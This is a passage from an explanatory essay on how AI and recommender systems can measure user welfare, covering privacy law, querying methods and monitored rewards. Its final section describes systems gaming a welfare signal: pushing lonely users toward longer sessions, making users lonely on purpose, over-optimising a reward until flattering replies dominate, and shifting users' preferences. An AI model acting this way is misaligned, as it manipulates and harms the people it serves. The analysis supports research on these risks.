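| All topic interests | Under 1.4 | Over 1.7 | −1.73 |

When Krause and Horvitz ignored privacy and kept adding attributes, the information gain levelled off at about 1.92 bits after 14 attributes. The seven attributes therefore provided nearly three-quarters of the available information.

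The result for topic interests is the most useful warning for anyone who plans to measure welfare, because it shows that low-sensitivity information can identify people when combined. Respondents considered an interest in news low in sensitivity, but 16 yes-or-no topics allow 65,536 profiles, about seven for every user in the data, and a complete profile often belonged to only one person. A wellness app could create the same problem by asking each evening whether the user slept well, since two weeks of answers have 16,384 possible patterns.

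Local search picked occupation first but later dropped it. Occupation was the best choice while the set was empty, but the attributes added later supplied much of the same information. It therefore contributed less and less, while respondents' unease about sharing it still counted in full. In the first round of removals, the score was higher without it. A team that evaluated each attribute separately would have ranked occupation first and collected it.

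Strictly, the one-third guarantee did not hold for these data, because it requires every set to score at least zero and the topic interests scored below zero. Krause and Horvitz mention that measuring every score relative to that of the full set would fix this, but doing so can weaken the guarantee. They estimate that checking every set of up to eight attributes would have taken 50 years, so a better set than the one they found may exist.

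The value of λ is less well supported than the method. All the respondents came from one company, which itself ran a search engine. The survey described a low-risk situation, in which the search engine would use the information for a single query and then discard it. People would probably want far more in return for letting a platform keep a loneliness score for years. The calibration also used the median answer, so about half of the respondents would want better terms than it offers. Reassuringly, the 64% who said they would share their occupation if it doubled search performance is close to the 57% of people in the search data who had given theirs.

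The risk calculation assumes that an adversary has only the same data as the search engine, but a colleague or relative could recognise someone from much less. Utility meant predicting clicks. A platform that wants to improve people's lives would have to replace click prediction with the value of each set of signals for human utility. As the pair of weak surveys showed, that value does not always have diminishing returns, and when it doesn't, even the one-third guarantee no longer holds.

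### Signals that the law rules out

The law rules out some candidates before anyone compares scores. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process only personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. Under this principle, called *data minimisation*, if a panel of 2,000 volunteers is enough to show whether a feed harms sleep, a platform cannot justify tracking every user's sleep by arguing that the extra data would have some value. To process health data at all, a company also needs explicit consent or another specific exception.

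The requirement to state a purpose makes it harder to look for harms that nobody has thought of. Asking consenting volunteers open questions about their lives is probably easy to defend, unlike keeping everyone's conversations in case they turn out to be useful.

The EU is revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they rejected a proposal to exclude some data that could identify a person from the definition of personal data. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. White describes changes to definitions, cookies, AI training and incident reports. Data minimisation remains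 in force, though the final text could still alter it.

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, so systems there generally can't use inferred emotions as a sign of welfare. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records, but kept this ban. The maximum fine for violating it is €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

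The ban is narrower than its wording suggests. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit it to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm. The medical exception is also narrow and does not cover general monitoring of well-being.

| Use of AI | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
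| Detecting burnout or depression among employees from their voices | Prohibited |
| Inferring a student's anxiety from typing rhythm | Prohibited |
| Inferring emotion from the content of written text | Outside the ban |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue to prevent accidents | Outside, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Detecting anger in the voices of a call centre's customers | Outside |
| Emotion recognition in a language app that someone chooses to use | Outside |
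| The same app when a school requires it | Prohibited |

An employer who wants to know whether an AI assistant is wearing out the staff therefore cannot use software to infer emotions from their faces on video calls, even with good intentions. The employer can still ask them or look at overtime. The loss may be small, because such software may not work. The European Commission cites serious doubts about it, since emotional expression varies greatly between cultures and even within one person. The Commission also points to the imbalance of power, which makes it hard for an employee or student to refuse.

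It remains unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions, and whether a mood counts as an emotion, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Many voice assistants could raise the same questions. Systems outside the ban must still comply with the GDPR. The Forum notes that, in a 2022 case, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several GDPR principles by analysing the emotions of employees and customers, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voices.

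### When a company is better off not knowing

Measuring can also create legal exposure, because a court may later order a company to hand over an internal study showing that its product harms people. Good's proof that free evidence never hurts does not apply here, because it assumes that observing does not change the outcomes.

Suppose a live feature earns a company 10 units and has a 30% chance of being harmful (the numbers are again invented). Without a study, injured users would struggle to prove their case, so the company expects to pay only 5 if the feature is harmful. Its expected profit is 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. With a perfectly accurate study, the company would keep a harmless feature and earn 10, but it would remove a harmful one, earn nothing and pay 25 for the documented damage. Its expected profit would then be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 25 = −0.5, so the study is worth −9 to the company.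 If removing a harmful feature would spare users a loss of 40, the same study is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12 to them.

The lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offer some evidence that this incentive is real. By January 2026, litigation in two California courts was already revealing documents that embarrassed technology companies (The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026)). When a federal trial opened in Oakland in August, lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of concealing internal research that showed Instagram was addictive to teenagers (Scottish Legal News' *US*). One document in the case described teenagers as "hooked" (The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026)). Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17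 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)).

The states' lawyers could quote this research only because Meta had done it, so another company could conclude that it is safer to commission none. Meta itself may have become less willing to do such research. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that newly unredacted documents show the company rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. This is the most direct evidence that a firm chose not to measure these effects, but it does not establish why, since a company can also turn down a study because its design is poor.

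The head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, gave a different picture of what the leadership knew. *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* (Bell, 2026) covers his testimony about employees limiting his exposure to data on teen safety. If Mosseri was unaware of this, the company had paid for data and then kept it from the person best placed to act on it. No verdict has resolved these questions. Meta settled the states' case during the trial, and in October it settled with a teenager during the trial of her claim that its apps had harmed her mental health (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)).

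The litigation therefore shows that firms have a reason not to measure harm, but not how often they act on it. Avoiding research also carries legal risk, because a message turning down a study can become evidence in court. Regulators can increase that risk. In the example, the company would run the study if it expected a penalty of more than 9 units for not running it. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their own risks, which could have this effect, but only if companies expect regulators to notice and punish a poor assessment.

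### Cheaper ways to observe

A company can reduce most of these costs by collecting less or by collecting it differently, and each method gives something up.

Coarser data are sometimes just as good. In the late-night example, the recommender needs only a record of whether the viewer stayed longer than planned, not the planned bedtime or the number of extra minutes. Krause and Horvitz found that people care a good deal about this sort of precision, for instance whether they share their age group or their date of birth. But if the company later learns that only overruns of more than an hour cause regret, it cannot work out from yes-or-no records how long each overrun was.

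Processing data on the user's device avoids sending them to the company. A phone could compare the time with the user's planned bedtime to determine whether to suggest stopping. Krause and Horvitz point out that such data are hard to move between devices and that the user depends on the device's security. The company's overseers also can't see the data, so the data can serve as a policy input but not as a held-out measure, unless the phone sends back a summary.

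Observing only a sampled panel protects the privacy of everyone outside it. Sampling suits held-out measures best, but it can miss rare harms. If a feature seriously harms one user in 10,000, a random panel of 5,000 has about a 61% chance of including nobody affected. Volunteers may also differ from people who would refuse to join.

Aggregation means reporting totals for groups instead of individual records, as some developers do when they study chat logs. Totals can hide harm to a small group, and they can still expose individuals. If a company reports how many of a team's 20 members feel lonely, and reports it again after one person leaves, anyone who sees both figures can subtract one from the other to learn that person's answer.

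*Differential privacy* addresses this problem by adding randomness, so that no result depends much on whether any one person took part. One example is an old survey technique called randomised response. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer honestly. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. When 10% of people are lonely, about 30% will say "yes", and the company can estimate the true rate from that figure. Yet a "yes" from a particular person raises the probability that they are lonely only from 10% to 25%. The survey needs about nine times as many respondents for the same precision, so protecting privacy this way takes up more of people's time.

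Krause and Horvitz see their approach as complementary to differential privacy, since a company can use theirs to decide which data are worth holding and differential privacy to guard access to those data.

### Privacy as a right

Many people would object to the idea of an exchange rate. If privacy is a right, a company may not expose someone's intimate life merely because others would gain enough from it. The survey by Krause and Horvitz allowed for this view by letting respondents say they would never share information of a given sensitivity, however much it improved search. Such refusals have little effect on a median as long as they are a minority of the answers.

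The objection is especially strong because the identification risk in the formula is an average. Suppose the attributes that a platform collects divide 1,000 users into ten groups, and that users within a group look identical. An adversary who guesses at random within the right group succeeds 1% of the time on average. The formula therefore gives the same risk whether every group has 100 members or one group has 991 and the other nine have one each, even though the adversary can identify nine people with certainty in the second case.

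Krause and Horvitz show that designers can instead treat privacy as a limit, maximising utility only among sets of attributes whose privacy cost stays below a fixed bound. One version requires *k-anonymity*, meaning that at least *k* people share each combination of attributes that occurs in the data. If *k* is 100, this rule allows the ten equal groups and rejects the arrangement that exposes nine people, however useful the data would be. To find a good set within the limit, designers can run the search with different values of λ and keep the most useful result that complies, but the one-third guarantee no longer applies.

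This answers much of the objection, but a limit does not protect against everything. If all 100 people in a group report insomnia, anyone who knows that a neighbour belongs to the group learns about the neighbour's insomnia without finding their record. The designers also have to decide whether to set the limit at 10 or 100, and a higher limit rules out more signals. They still have to weigh privacy against usefulness, but they do so once for everyone, and a large benefit to other users cannot later override their choice.

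Consent is another way to respect the right to privacy, since people can usually waive it. It works well for a paid volunteer who can leave at any time, but badly for an employee who thinks refusing would look suspicious. This is one reason to prohibit emotion recognition at work instead of leaving it to individual agreement. The prohibition also prevents some gains in welfare, because it applies even to a burnout detector that works and that employees would have welcomed.

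## Asking people while the system is running

In the approaches described so far, designers choose every signal before the system starts work. A prompt set to appear at midnight every night, for example, interrupts viewers who have the next day off as often as those who have an early shift. A system can instead decide during use whom to ask, when, and about what. Designers still have to write the possible questions, estimate how much each one burdens the person asked, and supply a rule for choosing among them. But the system can skip a question when it already has enough information to make the decision.

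A system that asks people only when it is uncertain saves their time, but it collects answers from unusual cases, so the average answer is a poor guide to how users in general are doing. Overseers who want to know that still need a random panel.

### When a question is worth its cost

The basic rule is to ask a question when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking, and to stop when this is no longer true of any remaining question. The expected improvement is the value of information, as for any other signal.

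In the late-night example, another video is worth +2 if the viewer does not regret it and −3 if they do, and suggesting a stop is worth 0. Suppose the viewer could reliably say whether they would regret the video, and that interrupting them to ask is worth −0.3 (an invented figure). If the chance of regret is 5%, the answer is worth only 0.15, because the system would almost always be right to play the video. If the chance is 40%, the two choices are equally good and the answer is worth 1.2. At 90%, the answer is worth 0.2. The system should therefore ask when the chance of regret is between 10% and 85%. If an interruption were worth −1, that range would shrink to between 33% and 50%.

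This version of the rule looks only at the next decision, but a question may be worth postponing. Reisinger and Tam (2023), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, study a controller that can either pay to see the current state or carry on with its present action. A Markov decision process is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Let *x* be the state the controller last saw, *n* the number of steps since then, *a* the present action, *r* the reward for a step, *c* the cost of looking and γ a discount on the future. If *y* is the unknown current state, the controller compares

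carrying on: E[*r*(*y*, *a*)] + γ*V*(*n* + 1, *x*, *a*)

looking: E[max<sub>*b*</sub> (*r*(*y*, *b*) + γ*V*(1, *y*, *b*))] − *c*

and takes the larger, which is *V*(*n*, *x*, *a*), the value of its position. Looking lets it pick the best action *b* for the state it finds.

Reisinger and Tam applied this to an existing model of HIV treatment, with one step per day. For a stable patient on the right treatment, a check was worthwhile only once 15 days had passed since the last one. For an untreated patient in worse condition, a check was worthwhile only up to day 53. After that, the model gives a high probability that the patient has died, so checking has little expected benefit. A welfare monitor that followed the same rule could stop checking on the people who had gone longest without a check. Designers might want to set a maximum gap between checks, regardless of the calculation's result.

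### Asking without probabilities

The stopping rule needs a probability for each possible answer. When designers can't justify one, they can use *minimax regret*. Regret here means the gap between the value of the chosen option and the value of the best option, given what the person actually wants. An option's maximum regret is its largest gap over all the preferences that are still possible:

maximum regret of *f* = max<sub>*r*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> [*V*(*g*, *r*) − *V*(*f*, *r*)]

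where *r* is a possible set of preferences and *g* is any alternative to *f*. The system picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

Suppose an hour of video is worth 2 units to a viewer, the first half hour provides 1.5 of those, and losing an hour of sleep takes away *w* units. The system's only information about *w* is that it lies between 0 and 4.

| Option | Value if *w* = 0 | Value if *w* = 2 | Value if *w* = 4 | Maximum regret |
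|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play for an hour | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Play for half an hour | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Suggest stopping now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Minimax regret selects the half hour, which is never more than 0.5 worse than the best choice. Comparing only the worst outcome of each option would mean always suggesting stopping, even to someone who lost nothing by staying up.

The system can now ask whether *w* is at least 2. Either answer still leaves every option with a maximum regret of 0.5 or more, but a second question then identifies the best option. If *w* is at least 2, the system asks whether it is at least 3. If it is, stopping is best, and if not, the half hour is best. If *w* is below 2, the system asks whether it is at least 1. The two answers bring regret to zero even though *w* is still uncertain by a whole unit.

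Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this idea to problems with many unknown values. Each question asks whether one value is above the midpoint of its possible range. To choose which value to ask about, their method multiplies the width of each range by how often the current plan, or the rival plan that could outperform it by the most, would use that value. It stops when the maximum regret is low enough.

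In random test problems with 50 unknown values, the method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. About 68% of the original uncertainty remained, because most of it did not affect the decision. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between servers, where the servers would supply the answers, the method asked about only 12% of 900 values, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. Few people would answer 200 questions, so a platform would have to spread them over many users and assume that those users want similar things.

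### Asking which side effects are acceptable

The same idea can protect attributes that an objective leaves out. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot whose user asks it to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that may hold something fragile. The robot treats every change as forbidden until the user explicitly allows it.

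Asking about every object would be tedious, so the method first works out which objects matter. For each combination of permissions, it finds the best route and notes what that route would change. In the example, one box and one door don't feature in any best route, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. The method then chooses a single question about a limited number of objects by comparing it with the question that might have been best in hindsight.

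Suppose, to simplify, that the carpet route is worth 10 points, opening the door and moving one box is worth 7, opening the door alone is worth 4, and a slow route that needs no permission is worth 0. If the robot can ask about only one object, it should ask about the carpet. At worst, the user refuses but would have allowed the door, which gives a regret of 4. If the robot asks about the door instead, the user might refuse but would have allowed the carpet, which gives a regret of 10. If the robot can ask about two objects, the carpet and the door are the best pair, with a maximum regret of 3.

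Sometimes the robot has no permitted route. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) let it ask about one object at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. In one of their examples, each of two plans needs two permissions, and both plans need permission A. The user has a 50% chance of granting A and a 60% chance of granting each of the other two. Asking about A first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both plans at once. The natural approach of starting with one of the likelier permissions takes 2.24. Similarly, if every plan an assistant is considering for someone's evening ends after midnight, it should ask about bedtime before restaurants.

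Both methods require a list of the objects the robot might disturb, and the user has to understand each item on it.

### Choosing the form of the question

People can give feedback in several ways, some of which take much more effort than others. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) proposes Adaptive Feedback Selection, a method for choosing which situations a robot asks about and what form of feedback it requests. A person might approve or reject an action, correct the robot as it moves, pick the safer of two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. When approving or correcting, the person can also indicate how bad the side effect was. The robot can also track where the person looks.

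Under this method, the system sorts situations into groups with similar features and asks for feedback more often in groups where people's answers contradicted its earlier predictions. It chooses a form of feedback by weighing how much information that form has supplied so far, how likely the person is to respond and how much effort responding takes, with a bonus for forms it has rarely received. It then trains a model to predict which actions cause mild or severe side effects, updates its plan, and repeats the process until it has used up its budget for questions.

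Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated settings. Its penalties for side effects were similar to or lower than those of alternative ways of choosing questions. The table shows the cost of completing the task (lower is better).

| Setting | Side effect | Task cost if the robot ignores side effects | Task cost with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | Damaging grass, especially where it is wet | 36 | 49 |
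| Room with vases | Breaking a vase | 36 | 63 |
| Pushing a box | Pushing it unwrapped through a hazard zone | 40 | 46 |
| Atari game *Freeway* | A car hitting the player's chicken | 61,661 | 1,727 |

In *Freeway*, avoiding the side effect also helps with the task, because each collision pushes the chicken back. In the room with vases, Anand and Saisubramanian's method raised the cost by 75%, although they conclude that it does not substantially affect task performance. Much of that increase was unavoidable, since even a robot with complete knowledge of the side effects had a cost of 54.

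No form of feedback was best in every task. Corrections worked well with few questions, but someone has to watch the robot constantly to give them. Asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better in the box-pushing task, but the reverse order worked better in the room with vases, so a fixed questionnaire could easily use the wrong order.

The method takes as given the burden of each form of feedback and the chance of a response, and it assumes that chance is constant over time. But a viewer who rates videos at eight in the evening may ignore the same request at one in the morning, when the answer would be most useful to a recommender. Gaze is also a doubtful sign of approval, because people stare at things that alarm them.

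### Paying to see the reward

In reinforcement learning, the learning system, called the agent, tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Most methods assume that the agent always sees this reward. In a *monitored Markov decision process*, the reward always exists, but the agent sees it only through a monitor, such as a sensor or a human supervisor. The monitor may be unavailable, or using it may carry a penalty. If the supervisor goes home, the agent's actions are still just as good or bad for people, but the agent no longer sees the reward for them.

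*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. Pressing a button incurs a penalty but switches on a monitor that reveals what the coins are worth. Many learning methods start with high estimates for anything untried and lower them when the observed reward is smaller. An agent using such a method goes straight to the small coin without pressing the button. It sees no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate and keeps returning to the same coin for ever. To discover that the other coin is better, it must first press the button, which seems to bring only a penalty.

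Parisi and colleagues' solution is to separate exploring from collecting reward. From time to time the agent seeks out the combination of situation and action it has tried least, however unpromising it looks, and it does this less often as it gains experience. They tested the method in small simulated worlds with several kinds of monitor, including one that deducted reward for each answer and one with several experts available one at a time. It was the only method that found the best behaviour in the vast majority of runs in every world.

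Once the agent has finished learning, it collects the large coin with the monitor off. This is sensible if coins never change, but a person who enjoyed late-night videos in the holidays may regret them during exams. A platform that likewise stopped asking once its estimates settled would miss the change. Trying every action is also harder to defend when an untried one might hurt someone.

This method's guarantee holds only if every reward is visible under some circumstances. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) deals with rewards that nobody can ever see. In its example, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. After enough failed attempts to find out, a cautious agent assigns the third path the worst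 possible value and takes the gold, even if that path leads to the chest.

Their method sets aside some rounds purely for trying to observe rewards, so that it doesn't give up too soon, and uses the rest to act on what it has seen. It did better than the method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 simulated benchmarks and about as well on the other five. In another test, some squares carried a large penalty that the agent could never see. Their cautious method learned to avoid those squares, while Parisi's kept visiting them because nothing corrected its initial guess.

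A recommender built this way would avoid any feature if it could never measure the feature's effect on something like friendship. This protects people from hidden harms but also deprives them of hidden benefits, and it gives a company a reason to make effects measurable. However, one polite answer from a user could end this caution, because once the recommender has observed any reward for an action, it replaces the pessimistic value for that action with an estimate based on what it observed, plus a bonus for uncertainty.

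Rare answers also slow learning. Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many steps the agent spends performing noticeably worse than the cautious ideal. This limit is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If that chance fell from 5% to one in 10,000, roughly the rate at which people answer Kuaishou's questionnaire, the limit would be 500 times higher.

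### How long answers take

The evidence for all these methods comes from calculations and simulations. The HIV schedules come from a mathematical model of patients, and the robots' users were computer programs. The *Freeway* test came closest to using human feedback, with recorded demonstrations and eye movements from people playing the game. None of these studies tested whether asking people left them better off.

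Researchers have measured how long people take to answer in at least some tasks. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed paid online participants as they judged whether words were positive or negative. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had data from 83 participants who picked the most positive word in a list and labelled it, and from 63 who ranked a list and marked where the positive words ended. Picking took about 4.0 seconds plus 0.6 seconds for each word in the list, while ranking took about 4.4 seconds per word. They then used simulated annotators to estimate how many answers a program needs before it can classify words with 75% accuracy. Multiplying that number by the time per answer gives the total answering time.

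| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the dividing line | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking four words reduces the number of questions by 85%, but it takes slightly longer overall than picking one, so a designer who counted only questions would choose the slower format. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues choose the question that yields the most information per second. With their interface, that meant ranking ten words at a time, which cut total learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

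These times are probably too low for questions about welfare. Deciding whether "scary" is a negative word is much easier than deciding which of four evenings was best for you. The participants had also agreed to spend the time, so the figures don't include the disruption caused by an interruption. Each participant answered only 20 scored questions of each type, so the study didn't test how someone would perform on the thousandth.

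### When the answers are wrong

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues mention that their model leaves out fatigue, which can undermine the stopping rule. Like the feed team that overrated its survey, a system that overrates a tired viewer's answers can make worse decisions than if it had not asked, and each interruption also burdens the viewer. To avoid relying on tired answers, designers could occasionally repeat a question and stop asking anyone whose answers have become inconsistent.

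Minimax-regret questioning is especially vulnerable to wrong answers, because each answer permanently rules out part of the range. Suppose losing an hour's sleep lowers the viewer's welfare by 3.5 units, but in a cheerful mood they say the loss is less than 2. The system then asks whether the loss is at least 1, gets a yes, and plays for half an hour. It calculates a regret of zero, but the true regret is 0.25, and no later answer within the remaining range can correct the mistake. Regan and Boutilier leave unreliable answers to future work. Asking again the same evening may not help, since the same mood can affect every answer.

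The form of a question can create errors too. In Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, a person who has to choose between two unsafe actions picks one at random, and the robot records the choice as acceptable. Similarly, an app that asks a viewer to choose between two upsetting videos could record that the viewer likes one of them. An option to reject both would fix this problem, but it wouldn't stop answers from changing with the wording of a question, which platforms have seen in their surveys.

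People can also answer carefully and be wrong about what an action will do. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a supervisor who wants a machine to reach a safe state but has mixed up the two switches that control it. Any instructions that seem right to the supervisor will lead to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in such a case, no reward function can both satisfy the supervisor and produce the outcome the supervisor wants. Asking the supervisor more questions about which switch to press would only make the system more confident in the wrong one.

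They propose finding out what outcome the person expects, then using the system's own model to work out how to achieve it. A late-night viewer may be unable to judge whether one more video would do any harm, but can say whether they want to feel rested tomorrow, so the system asks about that instead. It then needs other evidence about how videos affect sleep, perhaps from a panel of volunteers who keep sleep diaries. The robot with the boxes avoids this difficulty only because its user knows what is in them.

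That robot also asks only its user. If the carpet belongs to a flatmate, the user can still give permission, and the robot will count the route as safe. Similarly, a recommender could learn that a viewer is happy to watch until two in the morning without learning that the noise keeps a partner awake. If the viewer hasn't noticed, asking the viewer better questions won't help. The partner may not have an account, so the platform would have to recruit partners, parents or flatmates separately and ask them about their own sleep.

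## How a welfare signal can be gamed or used against people

An honest, well-timed answer can still harm the person who gives it if the system receiving it has a different goal from theirs. I. J. Good's proof that free information never hurts does not cover this case.

### One signal under two objectives

Suppose one in five users of a chat app is lonely, and the app can push people towards longer sessions (the numbers are invented). The system gains 2 units when it pushes a lonely user, who stays, and loses 1 when it pushes anyone else, who finds it annoying. Each push also lowers a lonely user's welfare by 5 units and, for simplicity, doesn't affect the welfare of other users.

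| Average per user | Push nobody | Push everybody | Push only lonely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's gain | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change in welfare | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Without a signal of loneliness, the system can choose only between the first two columns, so it pushes nobody. The signal makes the third column possible. The system gains 0.4 per user, and welfare falls by 1.0.

The same signal could have helped users. Suppose the app can also suggest phoning a friend, which is worth 3 to a lonely user and −1 to anyone else. A system that maximised welfare would not suggest this to everybody, because the average effect would be −0.2. With the signal, it would suggest it only to lonely users, for an average gain of 0.6 across all users.

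Blurring the signal gives only limited protection. The push is worthwhile whenever the chance that a user is lonely exceeds one in three, and a signal that is right more than two-thirds of the time can identify users above that threshold. Randomised response, the coin-flipping survey method described earlier, produces answers that are right 75% of the time, so a system that could link those answers to accounts would still gain by pushing everyone who said "yes".

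How long people take to notice a harm also matters. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that offers products to a user who learns their quality by trying them. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their faults are hidden for a while. In one version of the model, neither side knows which products are glossy. In the other, the platform has worked this out from data about similar people, and the user doesn't realise it. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform's knowledge benefits users, because steering them to a bad product is not profitable for long. If the gloss lasts, the platform's profits rise and users end up worse off, with larger losses when there are more products to choose from. These results assume that the user is unaware of what the platform knows, since a user who understood this could treat its offers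 with suspicion. A chat assistant's bad advice has a short-lived gloss if it backfires the next morning, but flattery that slowly isolates someone might take a year to do visible damage.

A little experimental evidence suggests that better observation can make a system with a flawed objective worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a simulated policymaker to set social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic. Its objective included infections and the severity of the rules but omitted their political cost. When the experimenters increased testing, which gave the policymaker more accurate information about the epidemic, its score on that objective hardly changed, but the true reward, which included political cost, fell slightly. This was a small effect in one simulation. Increasing the size of the models led to larger losses. True reward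 fell as models grew for five of the nine flawed objectives tested, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

### The incentive to control a measured variable

The example treats loneliness as a fixed fact that the system discovers, but a system can also make users lonely. Suppose each push has a 10% chance of making a user lonely who was not lonely before. If the system counts only the current session, it does not push users who aren't lonely, because each push loses 1. If it also counts the next ten sessions, the expected gain from later pushes is 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2, which outweighs the loss, so it pushes everybody. It still needs the loneliness signal to identify the users whom the first push made lonely.

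Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*, which a system has over a variable when influencing that variable is a means of raising the system's own utility. Their test uses the same influence diagrams as the test for the value of information, but it requires a path that runs forward along the arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the system's utility. The incentive cannot arise without such a path, and with one it arises for at least some of the numerical values the diagram allows, although the diagram can't show how strong it would be.

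In one example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to influence those opinions. It might, for instance, show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict.

The test gives different results for the three roles that a loneliness survey could have:

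- As a policy input for a system rewarded for session length, the survey does not create the incentive. A path already runs from the app's messages through loneliness to session length. But the survey makes the path much easier to exploit.
- As an objective term, the survey creates two paths. One runs from the app's messages through loneliness to the survey answer, which is the influence that designers want. The other goes straight from the messages to the answer. The app could take it by cheering people up for a minute before the question appears.
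- As a held-out measure, the survey has no arrow to the system's utility, so the system has no incentive to influence the answers.

Gaming is the use of that second path, the one that changes the measurement and leaves the person as lonely as before.

### Why a good predictor can fail

A signal can predict welfare well until a system starts to optimise it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the problem by splitting a learned reward, *r*, into two parts:

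*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

where *q* is true quality, *s* is a feature that people reward although it has no bearing on quality, and α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a chat model writes three kinds of reply, and its reward weights quality and flattery equally (α = 0.5). In this invented example, 45% of replies are poor, with a quality score of 0.1 and a flattery score of 0.1. Another 50% are sound, with a quality score of 0.6 and a flattery score of 0.2. The remaining 5% are gushing, with a quality score of 0.3 and a flattery score of 0.9. The correlation between reward and quality is 0.86, which most teams would be happy with. The system then writes several replies each time and keeps the one with the highest reward.

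| Replies to choose from | Average reward | Average quality | Share of gushing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 19% |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 56% |
| 64 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 96% |

Light selection helps because it mostly removes poor replies. Heavy selection fills the conversation with a kind of reply that was too rare to affect the original correlation, and quality falls below what it was with no selection. Unlike the harm from omitted attributes, this happens even though the objective includes a real measure of what people want.

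### Changing what people want

A system can control the user's own preferences. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes an app maker that uses a platform's predictions to find people at high risk of stress and help them. The platform can reduce its prediction error by making those people more stressed, so that its forecasts come true. The paper shows that this strategy is possible but offers no evidence that a platform has used it.

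*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tests a remedy on simulated users whose tastes change with what they see. One recommender only maximised engagement, while another was penalised for shifting their preferences. The table gives the value of each recommender's suggestions, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used as the standard | No penalty | Penalty |
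|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender was better when judged by the preferences users ended up with. A satisfaction survey at the end would have supported it, because it had changed the preferences of the people answering. By either of the other standards, its recommendations had slightly negative value.

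It is hard to say which standard is right. Someone who has come to love opera would not want a recommender to serve the tastes they had at fifteen. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may move preferences away from the course they would have taken under a baseline policy. Designers then have to choose the baseline, which is also a difficulty with penalties for side effects.

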